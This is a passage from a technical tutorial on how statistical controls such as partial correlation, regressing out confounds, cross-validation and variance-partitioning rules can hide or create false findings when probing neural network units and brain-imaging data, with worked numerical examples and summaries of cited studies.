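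The remaining 6% matters because both variables contain the same leftover curve, and the control has removed most of the other variation. If the attribute were unrelated to position, fitting the wrong curve to the unit would do no harm. *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre-treatment variables* (2024), a post about a statistics class, makes the same point about experiments with unequal groups. In its simulation, the treated group tends to have higher values of a background variable, so the estimated effect without adjustment is 0.60, while the true effect is 0.5. Linear adjustment works there because the simulated relationship is linear, but with real data some bias would remain.

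A control that assumes the wrong shape for a confounder's effect can hide a link as well as create one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied whether language models that write differently also make different mistakes. For each of the 703 pairs among 38 models, they measured how much the two models' answers to open-ended questions differed. The measure uses file compression, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They subtracted the part of the measure that depends only on how often each character occurs. They then measured how much more often than chance both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer on ten families of benchmarks.

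Capability is an obvious confounder, since it could affect both how models write and which questions they get wrong. Tieman and Markou controlled for each pair's average accuracy and for the gap between the two models. The estimate depended greatly on how they did it:

| Control for capability | Partial correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes |
|---|---|
| Linear | −0.026 |
| Quadratic | −0.110 |
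| Ranks | −0.143 |

With the linear control, there seems to be almost no relationship between how differently models write and how many mistakes they share. With the rank control, models that write differently share noticeably fewer mistakes. Elsewhere, the paper reports a similar estimate of −0.148 (95% interval −0.245 to −0.050) with a rank control for capability. The main analysis also controls for how much the answers differ in meaning, and its estimate is stronger, at −0.216. If the rank version is right, the linear control left some positive confounding that nearly cancelled the negative association.

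We can't judge which estimate is right by its size, and the rank specification that Tieman and Markou preferred also gives the strongest result. They justify it by the shape of the relationship with capability in their data. The quadratic control, which handles curvature differently, gives their choice some support because its estimate is much closer to the rank estimate than to the linear one. But as they acknowledge, controlling for ranks can remove a curved effect that always rises or always falls, yet can leave some confounding behind when the confounder's effect is linear in the original values.

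An analyst can check the shape by sorting the inputs by the control, dividing them into bins, and averaging the residuals in each bin. The averages should all be close to zero. In the example with position, the unit's average residual would be positive at the start and end of the text and negative in the middle. Datasets from neural networks are usually large enough that adding squared terms, or an indicator for each bin, reduces precision only slightly.

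### Information that linear regression cannot remove

Besides estimating correlations, researchers often use regression to prepare activations for a decoding probe. They regress each activation on the confounder and train the probe on the residuals, hoping that the probe can no longer use the confounder.

Regression is also used in brain imaging, where it is the most common way to control for confounds. Researchers regress head motion, or the scanner that a hospital uses, out of every measurement before training a model to predict, say, a diagnosis. *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions* (Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is not enough. Flexible models could still learn confounding information that regression had not removed, and the method could produce false positives in both real and simulated data.

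A regression control can leave confounding behind even in a layer with two units. Suppose each unit is either +1 or −1, and the two units always match when the speaker is a woman and always differ when the speaker is a man. Each unit is +1 half the time for both sexes, so its average doesn't depend on the speaker's sex. Regressing the speaker's sex out of the units therefore leaves them unchanged. A linear probe can't read the speaker's sex from these units, but a nonlinear probe can identify it every time by multiplying them.

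A confounder can also be identified from the spread of a measurement. If one scanner's values have three times the standard deviation of another's, subtracting each scanner's average doesn't remove this difference. Suppose the values are normally distributed and half the scans come from each scanner. A model that guesses the noisier scanner whenever a value is far from zero will be right about 74% of the time from a single measurement, and nearly always if it has hundreds of independent ones.

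Dinga and colleagues propose adjusting the model's predictions instead of its inputs. They train the model as usual, then divide its performance into a part that the confounds can explain and a part that is independent of them. The simplest version is the variance partitioning described earlier, with the model's predictions and the confounds as predictors of the outcome. The analyst then has only one variable to adjust, however complicated the confounder's influence on the model was.

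Suppose a nonlinear probe predicts a speaker's accent from our two units, but only because the men and women in the dataset come from different regions. Its predictions depend only on the speaker's sex, so they don't improve a regression for accent that already includes sex. Training the probe on residuals would have given a false positive.

Dinga and colleagues also use non-parametric adjustments to allow for a curved relationship between the predictions and the confounder, but noise in the measured confounder can still leave confounding behind. The method also evaluates only the model that the analyst trained. A probe that learned to rely on the speaker's sex might have ignored a weaker accent signal in the activations, and would then seem to add nothing beyond the speaker's sex. Conditional probing reduces this risk because it gives the probe the confounder during training.

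### A control that is missing

If a regression leaves out a confounder, it assigns the confounder's effect to the attributes that correlate with it. In the first example, formality determines the unit's activation with a standardized coefficient of 0.8, and word length has no effect. A regression on word length alone gives it a coefficient of 0.56, which is formality's effect multiplied by the correlation between formality and word length. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It affects every encoding analysis, because no table of labelled attributes contains everything a network might respond to.

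Leaving out one of several controls can change a conclusion. When Tieman and Markou controlled for the capability gap between two models but not for their average capability, their estimate was −0.037 instead of −0.148.

An analyst can't test for an unmeasured confounder, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to fully explain a partial correlation. A partial correlation of 0.21 would disappear if the missing variable correlated at about 0.46 with both the unit and the attribute after the existing controls, since 0.46 × 0.46 is about 0.21. For a partial correlation of 0.09, correlations of 0.3 would be enough. If the strongest confounders already in the regression have weaker correlations than the missing one would need, this explanation is less likely.

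Bias can remain when researchers train a network without a confounder and then try to remove its influence. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that the network's predictions can be uncorrelated with the confounder and still be biased by it.

Their motivating example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is related to misuse for social reasons and is also visible in a scan, so the network may predict misuse for any brain that looks male. To see why removing the correlation doesn't solve this, suppose that men score on average 1 point above the mean on a test for misuse and women 1 point below, and that the brain has no effect on the score. The dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and each scan yields only brain size, which has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of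 0.6 with being male.

A linear model trained on the scans alone will predict a score of 0.6 times brain size. The average prediction is 0.36 for men and −0.36 for women. If we subtract each sex's average from its predictions, the predictions no longer correlate with sex. But a man whose brain is one unit larger than the average man's still gets a prediction that is 0.6 too high. The model learned this coefficient because brain size correlates with sex, and subtracting the averages does not change it. If the model had received sex as an input during training, it would have given brain size a coefficient of zero.

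Pfeuffer and colleagues prove this more generally, assuming that the expected outcome is a sum:

expected outcome = constant + *f*(scan) + *g*(confounder)

Here *f* is the effect of the scan, which can be any function that the network can compute, and *g* is the direct effect of the confounder. A network that minimizes squared error without access to the confounder learns *f*(scan) plus the average value of *g* among people with that scan. This second term is the bias. Subtracting the average prediction for each value of the confounder doesn't generally remove it. Training the network under a constraint that its average prediction must not vary with the confounder doesn't generally recover the scan's effect either. (It can also remove a real effect, if the confounder influences the outcome by changing the brain.)

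A partial correlation avoids this mistake because it removes the control from both variables before estimating their relationship. In the example, removing sex from the misuse scores leaves only random variation, which brain size can't predict. The method of Dinga and colleagues also gives the right answer, since the predictions explain nothing about misuse beyond what sex explains. Their method measures the model's performance, but it wouldn't make the predictions for individual men and women safe to use.

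The remedy of Pfeuffer and colleagues is to include the confounder in the model's last layer:

1. Split the data in two and train an ordinary network on one half.
2. Keep everything except the last layer. On the other half, fit a new last layer that predicts the outcome from the network's final representation and the confounder together, with a ridge penalty.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two models.
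4. To make a prediction for a new scan, average the model's output over the values of the confounder in the dataset.

The whole network isn't trained together with the confounder because, in a small sample, a flexible network can imitate the confounder's effect, and the data then can't show whether to attribute that effect to the network or the confounder. The representation and the last layer need separate halves of the data because fitting both on the same data would bias the estimates.

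One test of the method used artificial images, so the true effect of each image was known. The images were made of strips whose brightness depended partly on a confounder, and each setting was repeated on 50 new datasets. With the new method, the error in the estimated image effect shrank towards zero as the datasets grew, however strong the confounder was. Without the confounder in the model, a bias remained at every sample size and grew with the confounder's strength. This was also true when the predictions were made uncorrelated with the confounder afterwards. Training everything together worked too, but required more data.

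The method did not recover the image's full effect when one of the strips encoded the confounder perfectly. When the confounder was measured with noise, then like a partial correlation, the method corrected only part of the bias, even in very large samples.

Pfeuffer and colleagues also tested the control on real brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They resampled the training data to create an artificial link between age and heavy drinking, then tested the models on a group without this link. The artificial link lowered an ordinary network's AUC from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only when separate data were used for the last layer.

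The proof assumes that the effects are additive. If the same brain feature indicated misuse in men but not in women, the formula would be wrong, and the paper leaves such interactions to future work. This limitation matters for neural network representations because Houghton and colleagues found that the effect of being a verb differs considerably from word to word.

The method also estimates how much a scan contributes to an outcome, not what a layer encodes. It changes only the last layer's weights, so a probe could decode age from the layer below just as well after the correction as before.

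## When does a control remove real signal or create false signal?

A control can distort the result even when the analyst measures it without error and fits the right curve. The formula for a partial correlation uses only three correlations, so it treats a variable that carries a real effect the same way as one that produces a false link. To interpret the result, an analyst has to know which variables affect which.

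### Mediators

Suppose a language model answers trivia questions and is more confident about topics that were common in its training data. A unit in a late layer responds to the model's confidence:

common topic → confidence → unit

If each arrow stands for a correlation of 0.8 and there is no other connection, the correlation between the unit and how common the topic is will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Controlling for confidence reduces it to zero.

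Confidence is a mediator here, meaning that the topic affects the unit through it. Zero is the right answer if the analyst wants to know whether the topic affects the unit by some other route. But switching from an obscure topic to a common one would raise the unit's activation, so zero is the wrong answer to whether the topic affects the unit at all.

The earlier example of clauses and sentence length has the same structure, since adding a clause usually makes a sentence longer. Controlling for length was still appropriate there, because the analyst wanted to know whether the unit responds to clauses themselves rather than only to length. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) raises the same issue for brain imaging, where a supposed confound may be a common cause of two measurements or may mediate the link between them.

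### Colliders

Now take a unit in an early layer, whose activation equals how common the topic is. A second attribute, how clearly the question is worded, has nothing to do with the topic. The model's confidence is the sum of the two plus random noise, and all three parts have a variance of 1:

common topic (= unit) → confidence ← clear wording

A variable that two others both affect is a collider. The unit's correlation with clear wording is zero. Each of them correlates with confidence at 1/√3, or about 0.58, so their partial correlation given confidence is

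(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

The control has created this link. If the model is fairly confident about a question on an obscure topic, the wording was probably clear enough to offset the topic's obscurity. So among questions with the same confidence, clear wording goes with obscure topics and with low activation of the unit.

If a confounder is measured with random error, controlling for it leaves some of the confounding in place. Controlling for a collider creates a false correlation, which random error in the collider weakens. If confidence were exactly the sum of topic and wording, controlling for it would create a false correlation of −1 between topic and wording.

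Filtering the data can have the same effect as a regression control. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions, 25 for each combination of topic (common or obscure) and wording (clear or unclear), and the model fails only when the topic is obscure and the wording is unclear. If the researcher keeps only the 75 questions the model answered correctly, topic and wording correlate at −0.5 in the filtered set.

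### Suppression

Controlling for a variable can also reveal a real link that was hidden. Suppose a unit responds to long clauses, so its activation rises with sentence length but, for a given length, falls with the number of clauses. Length and the number of clauses correlate at 0.7, as before. The unit correlates with length at 0.6 but with the number of clauses at zero, because sentences with more clauses also tend to be longer, and the effect of the extra length cancels the effect of the extra clauses.

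Controlling for length removes the second influence:

(0 − 0.6 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)] ≈ −0.74

In a regression on both attributes, length has a coefficient of about 1.18 and the number of clauses about −0.82. The number of clauses has no correlation with the unit, but adding it to the regression raises R² from 0.36 to 0.71. Statisticians call this suppression. An analyst who first discarded every attribute with a raw correlation near zero would miss it.

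### Why the correlations can't identify the pattern

The same three correlations can have different causes. In the table below, "attribute" means the property whose link to the unit the analyst wants to test.

| What affects what | Unit and attribute | Unit and control | Attribute and control | Partial correlation | Does the attribute affect the unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control affects both (confounder) | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | No |
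| The attribute acts through the control (mediator) | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Yes |
| The attribute and the control both affect the unit (suppression) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.74 | Yes |
| The unit and the attribute both affect the control (collider) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.74 | No |

The partial correlation is right in the first and third rows, and the raw correlation is right in the second and fourth. More data would not help, because the rows in each pair agree exactly.

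The order of events in a network can rule out some of these patterns. A sentence's length is fixed before the network reads it, so a unit can't affect the length, which excludes the last row when length is the control. This doesn't hold for text the model wrote itself, because its own activations helped determine how long the sentences are. A later layer also can't affect an earlier one while the network processes a given token. Analysts of brain data seldom know the order of events this firmly.

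A model's confidence, or any other part of its output, is a risky control because it depends on the model's units as well as on the input. If the model computes its confidence before the layer under study, confidence can be a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the attribute's real effect. If the unit helps determine confidence, confidence can be a collider, and controlling for it may make the unit appear to track other things that affect confidence. In a deep network, the same control can cause both problems, since confidence may build up over many layers.

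Controlling for a variable that the unit affects also weakens real links. Suppose the topic affects an early unit, the unit affects confidence, and each link has a correlation of 0.8. Nothing is confounded, but controlling for confidence lowers the correlation between topic and unit from 0.8 to about 0.62.

Controlling for a model's output is sometimes appropriate. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probabilities because they wanted to know whether a model's stated confidence reflects anything beyond those probabilities. An analyst who only wants to know what a unit responds to has no such reason to control for the output.

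### Removing a confound before fitting a probe

A decoding analysis can use the right control variable and still apply it incorrectly. Most decoding studies use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts called folds, train the probe on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Researchers who also want to remove a confound must decide whether to do so before or after dividing the data.

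In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte compared the options on brain scans of 217 people. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender and wanted to control for brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. Brain size alone predicted gender with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance.

| Procedure | Score on the brain scans | Bias, according to Snoek and colleagues |
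|---|---|---|
| Drop people until brain size and gender no longer correlate significantly | Often as high as with no control, or higher, though 40–46% of the people were gone | Upward |
| Regress brain size out of the whole dataset, then divide it into folds | Significantly below chance in every white-matter analysis and some grey-matter ones | Downward |
| Fit the regression on the training folds only, then apply it to the test fold | Lower than with no control, but significantly above chance in every analysis | Little or none |

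Regressing out a confound over the whole dataset can make a classifier score below chance, because it makes the averages in the test fold depend on those in the training folds. Suppose a dataset has 50 patients and 50 healthy people, and the confound coincides with the diagnosis. After the regression, the two groups have exactly the same average on every feature. Five people from each group are then held out for testing. If the remaining 45 patients average 0.1 above the remaining 45 healthy people on one feature, the five held-out patients must average 0.9 below the five held-out healthy people for the overall averages to match. The classifier learns that patients have higher values on that feature and is then tested on people for whom the reverse is true.

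With many features, these reversals add up. In simulated data with no signal, Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 0% when the confound matched the target perfectly and there were 1,000 features. When they fitted the regression only on the training folds, accuracy stayed at chance however strong the confound was. Chyzhyk and colleagues also recommend estimating the confound's effect from the training data alone.

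The downward bias does more harm when it is less obvious. An accuracy of 0% is easy to recognize as a mistake, but when the bias reduces a real accuracy of 60% to 50%, the result looks like an ordinary negative one. Snoek and colleagues suggest that this may explain a disagreement between two earlier studies. Todd and colleagues (2013) could decode from brain activity which rule a person was following, but the effect disappeared in many brain regions once they regressed out reaction times over the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues (2014) controlled for reaction times differently and found widespread decoding.

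This argument applies equally to network activations because it doesn't depend on anything specific to brains. Larger datasets reduce the bias, but slowly. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent units that carry no information about the target, and the confound coincides with the target. By a rough calculation, ten-fold cross-validation on 100,000 inputs would still give an accuracy of about 38% instead of 50%. If the confound correlated with the target at 0.8, the accuracy would be about 46%.

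Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that an overly flexible control also explains variance in the features by chance, and may then remove signal unrelated to the confound. Fitting the regression on the training folds doesn't prevent this.

### Does dropping data inflate accuracy?

Snoek and colleagues attribute the upward bias to which people were dropped. In the grey-matter and white-matter scans, the classifier did worse on the people they dropped than on those they kept. They illustrated this with the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets, chosen to make the effect easy to see. Dropping data raised the accuracy from 59% to 80%, and the classifier got 75% of the dropped cases wrong, compared with 20% of the others. When the simulated data contained almost no signal, dropping cases left accuracy at chance, so the procedure seems to exaggerate real effects more than it creates false ones.

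However, suppression would produce the same evidence without any bias. Take the unit that equals *s* − *c* in the lopsided picture dataset. It is zero for all but the 10 exceptions, so a probe for shape has to guess on the 90 ordinary pictures and gets about 55 of the 100 right. To balance the dataset, we drop 80 of the ordinary pictures. The probe now gets 15 of the remaining 20 right, or 75%. The dropped pictures were all hard to classify, but 75% is the correct accuracy for balanced data, and the unit does respond to shape.

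So harder cases among the dropped data do not prove that the new accuracy is inflated. It overestimates accuracy on the original population, which is part of Snoek and colleagues' objection, but someone who asks what a layer encodes may care more about accuracy on the balanced population. The 2019 journal version is also slightly more cautious than the preprint, and concludes that regression within each fold is the only tested method that "appears to" control for confounds appropriately.

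### Confound leakage

Fitting the regression on the training folds can still create false signal if the probe is nonlinear. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that regressing out a confound can put information about it into features that contained none.

Many units in a network are zero for most inputs, and regressing out an attribute can turn those zeros into values that identify it. Suppose a unit in a speech model averages 0.10 for women and 0.12 for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Regressing out the speaker's sex subtracts each group's average from its activations, so a zero becomes −0.10 for a woman and −0.12 for a man. A zero gave no information about the speaker's sex before the regression, but the adjusted value identifies it exactly. A nonlinear probe can use this to predict anything that correlates with sex. Logistic regression, a common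 linear probe, can't learn to predict sex from the adjusted training data, because the two groups now have the same average.

Hamdan and colleagues found this problem with yes-or-no features and with features rounded to a few digits. In a heart disease dataset, they used the diagnosis itself as the control, which should have made the diagnosis impossible to predict. A decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, had an AUC of 0.74 before the regression and 0.99 after. The tree also shrank from 117 nodes to 5, because a few tiny differences in the residuals were now enough to predict the diagnosis.

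Leakage can occur in continuous features too, if their distribution is skewed or otherwise far from normal. Subtracting an average can then shift the groups so that they overlap less. In one simulation, Hamdan and colleagues generated 100 random features unrelated to the target and again used the target as the control. After the regression, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted the target with an R² of 0.23 from skewed features and about zero from normally distributed ones. The effect grew with the number of features. Activations are often skewed and a layer may have thousands of them, so nonlinear probes of networks seem at least as exposed to leakage as models of medical data.

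Hamdan and colleagues used the target itself as the control on ten standard datasets. Regressing it out improved prediction in five to eight of the datasets, depending on the nonlinear model, but lowered performance with logistic regression, as it should. Regressing out weaker controls, which correlated with the target at 0.2 to 0.8, also improved a random forest's performance in five of the ten datasets.

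Hamdan and colleagues also give a realistic example, in which a random forest predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 measurements of the speech of 126 people. Depression often accompanies ADHD, and in this dataset a depression score correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61. The AUC was 0.71 without any control and rose to 0.91 after they regressed out the depression score.

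A rise like this could be suppression, meaning that depression had been masking signs of ADHD in the voice. To test this, they shuffled each speech measurement among the people before the regression, so it contained no information about anyone's ADHD. The AUC was still 0.84. Most of the apparent success therefore came from depression scores that the regression had added to the features. In a clinic, such a model could diagnose ADHD in people because they were depressed.

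The shuffling test takes little compute and can be run whenever a nonlinear probe is fitted to residuals, but it can miss leakage. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the feature and the target were related only through the confound, yet regressing out the confound raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffling the feature gave an R² of about zero, so the test missed the leakage. The leakage appeared only when they shuffled within each value of the confound, which preserved the feature's different distributions in the two groups. They know of no test that can exclude leakage completely.

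The test matters because prediction can improve after a control for more than one reason. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that removing age, sex and education slightly improved models' predictions of scores on the Trail Making Test, a test of attention and mental flexibility. The paper infers that information about these variables had leaked into the features. That is plausible, since the variables correlated strongly with the scores and there were many features, but suppression could also explain such a small difference.

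Controlling for a variable can create a link through either collider bias or leakage. Collider bias requires the control to be a consequence of both variables, but leakage comes from the arithmetic of subtraction, so it can happen with any control that correlates with the target, whatever the causal order.

### The same analysis approach

An analyst can catch many of these errors by running the whole procedure on data where the right answer is known. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, propose three such checks, each of which uses exactly the same method as the main analysis:

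- Run it on variables from the design of the experiment, such as the order of the trials. The ones that should not matter should give chance accuracy.
- Run it on other measurements, such as reaction times, that might reflect a confound.
- Run it on simulated data with no effect, to see how often it reports one.

Their main example shows why the method has to be the same. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two, so the order is balanced. Suppose the brain responds only to the order, with a value of 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second one. Both conditions then average 15, and a t-test correctly finds no difference.

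A classifier trained on three runs and tested on the fourth has an accuracy of 0%. If the held-out run is one where A came first, A averages 16.7 in the other three runs and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns to label higher values as A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out. Whole-dataset regression fails for the same reason. If the whole dataset is balanced, removing part of it unbalances the rest in the opposite direction.

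A researcher who suspected that reaction times were responsible might check them with a t-test. If reaction times also depended only on trial order, the t-test would find no difference between conditions and falsely reassure the researcher, whereas the cross-validated classifier, applied to the reaction times, would again give 0% accuracy and reveal the problem. Görgen and colleagues also found with their approach that even a linear classifier can sometimes decode two conditions that differ only in variance.

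The same problem can arise with language models. Suppose a researcher looks for a representation of truth using four sentence templates. The true statement is longer than the false one in two templates and shorter by the same amount in the other two. If a layer tracks only length, a probe trained on three templates and tested on the fourth will get every statement wrong. Running the same probe on sentence length alone, with the same folds, would reveal this before the researcher examined any activations.

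Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, used the approach to choose between controls. They used brain scans taken at ages 14, 19 and 22 to predict which of about 1,200 young people from eight sites in Europe would misuse alcohol by age 22. Drinking differed by sex and site, and both are detectable in a scan. So they also used the same models to predict sex and site from the scans, and misuse from sex and from site. Without any control, all the predictions were significantly better than chance.

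They then repeated the tests with three controls:

- After they regressed sex and site out of the scans, the scans should no longer have predicted either. But in some cases the nonlinear models still could.
- When they dropped people from the larger groups until the groups were balanced, sex and site no longer predicted misuse. But the scans no longer predicted it significantly either.
- When they instead balanced the training data by repeating people from the smaller groups, sex and site again predicted nothing, and the scans still predicted misuse.

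Rane and colleagues attribute the first failure to nonlinear traces of sex and site that a linear regression can't remove. Leakage, which Hamdan and colleagues described a year later, would look the same in this test. In the second result, dropping people lowered accuracy, the opposite of what Snoek and colleagues found. Rane and colleagues attribute this to the loss of 100 to 250 people from the training data, which would hide a weak effect.

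They chose the third method and tested it once on data they had set aside. For binge drinking, their models were 73% to 78% accurate, depending on participants' age when scanned (chance is 50%).

When Rane and colleagues tested the models on a site left out of training, accuracy was no longer significantly above chance for any age. The models did consistently badly on young people from Dublin and Nottingham, and always better than chance on those from Dresden, Mannheim and Hamburg. The link between brain structure and drinking may differ from place to place, or the models may still have been using information about the site. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend splitting data this way for any categorical confound, because a probe can't improve its accuracy by recognising a site, speaker or sentence template that was not in its training data.

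## What happens when the attributes are strongly entangled?

When two attributes nearly always occur together, a regression can still estimate how a unit responds to each, but much less precisely. Statisticians call the problem collinearity and measure it with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of one attribute's variance that the other attributes in the regression predict. With only two attributes, it is their squared correlation. The variance of the attribute's coefficient is larger by this factor than it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated, and the standard error is larger by the factor's square root.

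| Correlation between the attributes | VIF | Standard error multiplied by | Uncorrelated inputs that would be as precise as 1,000 of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 20 |

Collinearity makes the coefficients less precise but doesn't bias them, and more data restores the precision. Suppose attributes A and B correlate at 0.95, contribute equally to a unit and jointly explain half of its variance. Each then has a standardized coefficient of 0.36. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 0.23, so neither coefficient is significant. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.07 and both are clearly significant.

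### Why a small unique share does not mean absence

More data doesn't help divide the explained variance between the attributes. Alone, A and B each explain 48.75% of this unit's variance, and together they explain 50%. Each has a unique share of only 1.25%, and 47.5% is shared.

A second unit depends on A alone, which also explains half of its variance. A's unique share is 4.9%, B's is 0%, and the other 45.1% is shared. The units respond to the attributes very differently, but in both units at least 90% of the explained variance is shared between A and B.

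The unique shares are small because of the dataset. For standardized attributes with a correlation of *r*, an attribute with coefficient *b* has a unique share of

*b*² × (1 − *r*²)

For the first unit this is 0.128 × 0.0975, or 0.0125. The first factor describes how the unit responds to the attribute, while the second describes only how the attributes vary together. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call the resulting loss "correlation bias". As the correlation rises, the unique share and the partial correlation both approach zero, while the coefficient stays the same and its confidence interval widens. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that the low value is still technically correct, because dropping an attribute that has a near-duplicate hardly affects the prediction.

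Verdinelli and Wasserman propose estimating how much the attribute would matter if it were independent of the others. In a linear regression, this is the squared coefficient times the attribute's full variance. For each attribute in the first unit it equals 0.128, ten times the unique share, but the confidence interval is wider. If the relationship isn't assumed to be linear, the estimate also depends on how the unit would respond to combinations of attributes that rarely occur in the data.

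### What is left of a nearly duplicated attribute?

Suppose that half of 1,000 pictures show squares, half are red, and shape and colour correlate at 0.95. Only 25 pictures are then red non-squares or non-red squares. If we code each attribute as +1 or −1 and regress shape on colour, the residual is ±1.95 for those 25 pictures and ±0.05 for the other 975, so the 25 account for 97.5% of the residual variance. A partial correlation between a unit and shape, controlling for colour, is therefore almost entirely a test of how the unit responds to those 25 pictures.

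Testing on the exceptions is sensible because only they can show which attribute the unit follows. But 25 pictures may be unusual in other ways, and labelling errors affect them far more than they affect the whole dataset. If 1% of the shape labels are wrong, over a quarter of the apparent exceptions are ordinary pictures with the wrong label.

The residual of a numerical attribute can also have its own meaning. For example, the number of characters in a text and the number of tokens carry nearly the same information. Controlling the character count for the token count leaves a residual that roughly measures whether the text has more characters per token than usual. Texts made of common words have more characters per token because language models split rare words into several short tokens. A unit that correlates with this residual may therefore be responding to how common the words are rather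 than to length.

When two attributes A and B are perfectly correlated, regressing one on the other leaves no residual, so these controls cannot separate their effects. If B always equals A and a unit's activation is 0.7A, then 0.7B, 0.35A + 0.35B and 10A − 9.3B all describe it equally well. Ridge regression still assigns each attribute a coefficient of 0.35, because its penalty favours small coefficients. That even split comes from the penalty and doesn't show which attribute the unit follows.

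One attribute can also be redundant by definition while the other is not. A city's country determines its continent, so once a regression contains an indicator for each country, adding continent can't improve the fit. Continent's unique share is therefore zero in every network, even one with a unit that responds only to continent.

### Rules for dividing the shared variance

Analysts who want one number per attribute, with the numbers adding up to the explained variance, need a rule for allocating the part that the attributes explain jointly.

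The best-known rule for dividing shared variance is the Shapley value, originally a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. The regression version, described in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026), adds the attributes one at a time, records how much each raises R², and averages each attribute's increases over every possible order. With two attributes, each gets its unique variance plus half of the shared variance.

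When attributes are strongly correlated, a unit that ignores one of them can still seem to depend on it. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, show that if an output equals one attribute, the Shapley rule assigns a second, unused attribute a share of the variance equal to half the squared correlation between the two. They prefer a proportional rule, which for two attributes divides the explained variance in proportion to how much each explains beyond the other. In one example, an output is the sum of two attributes plus 0.001 times a third, which correlates at 0.9 with the first. The Shapley rule assigns the third attribute 20% of the variance, while the proportional rule assigns it 0.00005%.

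A third option is to give all the shared variance to whichever attribute seems strongest.

| Rule | Unit that depends equally on A and B | Unit that depends only on A |
|---|---|---|
| Unique shares only | A 1.25%, B 1.25% | A 4.9%, B 0% |
| Shapley | A 25%, B 25% | A 27.4%, B 22.6% |
| Proportional | A 25%, B 25% | A 50%, B 0% |
| Strongest takes the shared variance | One gets 48.75%, the other 1.25% | A 50%, B 0% |

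The proportional rule does best in this table, which assumes that we know the unique shares exactly. With 100 inputs, if the estimate for A were one standard error too high and B's correspondingly low, the rule would give A about 95% of the first unit's explained variance. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) notes the same trade-off: when attributes are correlated, the Shapley rule has narrow confidence intervals and the proportional rule has wide ones. When the correlation is almost perfect, the Shapley rule gives equal shares whatever the data, while the proportional rule's shares depend on the data.

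The proportional rule also gives nothing to an attribute that acts only through another attribute. In the earlier example, a common topic raises a model's confidence, and confidence raises a unit's activation, so topic would get zero. The Shapley rule would give topic 20 of the 64 percentage points that topic and confidence explain together.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, describes an experiment that helps show whether any of these rules matches what networks do with near-duplicates. Networks were trained to report which of six shapes were present in computer-generated pictures, with varying correlation between the presence of a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a many-sided ball). They were then tested on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus never fell. Accuracy on the icosphere fell only once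 the training correlation reached about 0.9, or a lower value when there were fewer training pictures. At a perfect correlation, accuracy was 99.5% on the torus but only 43.1% on the icosphere, so the networks had apparently learned to detect the torus and report both shapes.

But when the sphere and the icosphere always appeared together, accuracy was about 72% for each. If each shape is in about half of the test pictures, a network that marked both as present whenever either one was would get about 75%. So a network may rely on one of two duplicates or on both, and no fixed rule for dividing variance can be right in every case.

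### When the directions overlap

In the balanced picture dataset, shape and colour are uncorrelated, but the cosine between their directions is 0.6. Projecting the activations onto the shape direction therefore gives *s* + 0.6*c*, where *s* is the shape value and *c* is the colour value.

The variance inflation factor and the shared variance don't detect overlap between the directions for shape and colour, because both measures depend only on the correlation between the attributes. Here the attributes are uncorrelated, so the variance inflation factor is 1 and the shared variance is zero. A regression of the activations on shape and colour recovers both directions correctly. The overlap causes problems when someone reads an attribute by projecting onto its direction, or edits the layer along it.

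Subtracting 0.75 times unit 2 from unit 1 removes colour from the reading but adds noise. If both units have independent noise of equal variance, the noise variance of the corrected reading is 1.56 times that of unit 1 alone. This factor is 1 / (1 − 0.6²), the variance inflation formula with the cosine, 0.6, in place of the correlation.

Correlated data can also make separate directions look alike. Researchers often represent an attribute by a concept activation vector, a direction that separates examples with the attribute from examples without it. One simple method takes the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the lopsided dataset, where unit 1 equals shape, unit 2 equals colour and the two correlate at 0.8, this gives vectors proportional to (1, 0.8) for shape and (0.8, 1) for colour. Their cosine is about 0.98, though the true directions are at right angles. Fitting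 a linear classifier would give the right direction here. In the balanced dataset, however, the difference of averages is correct, and the classifier's weights, (1, −0.75), are tilted away from colour.

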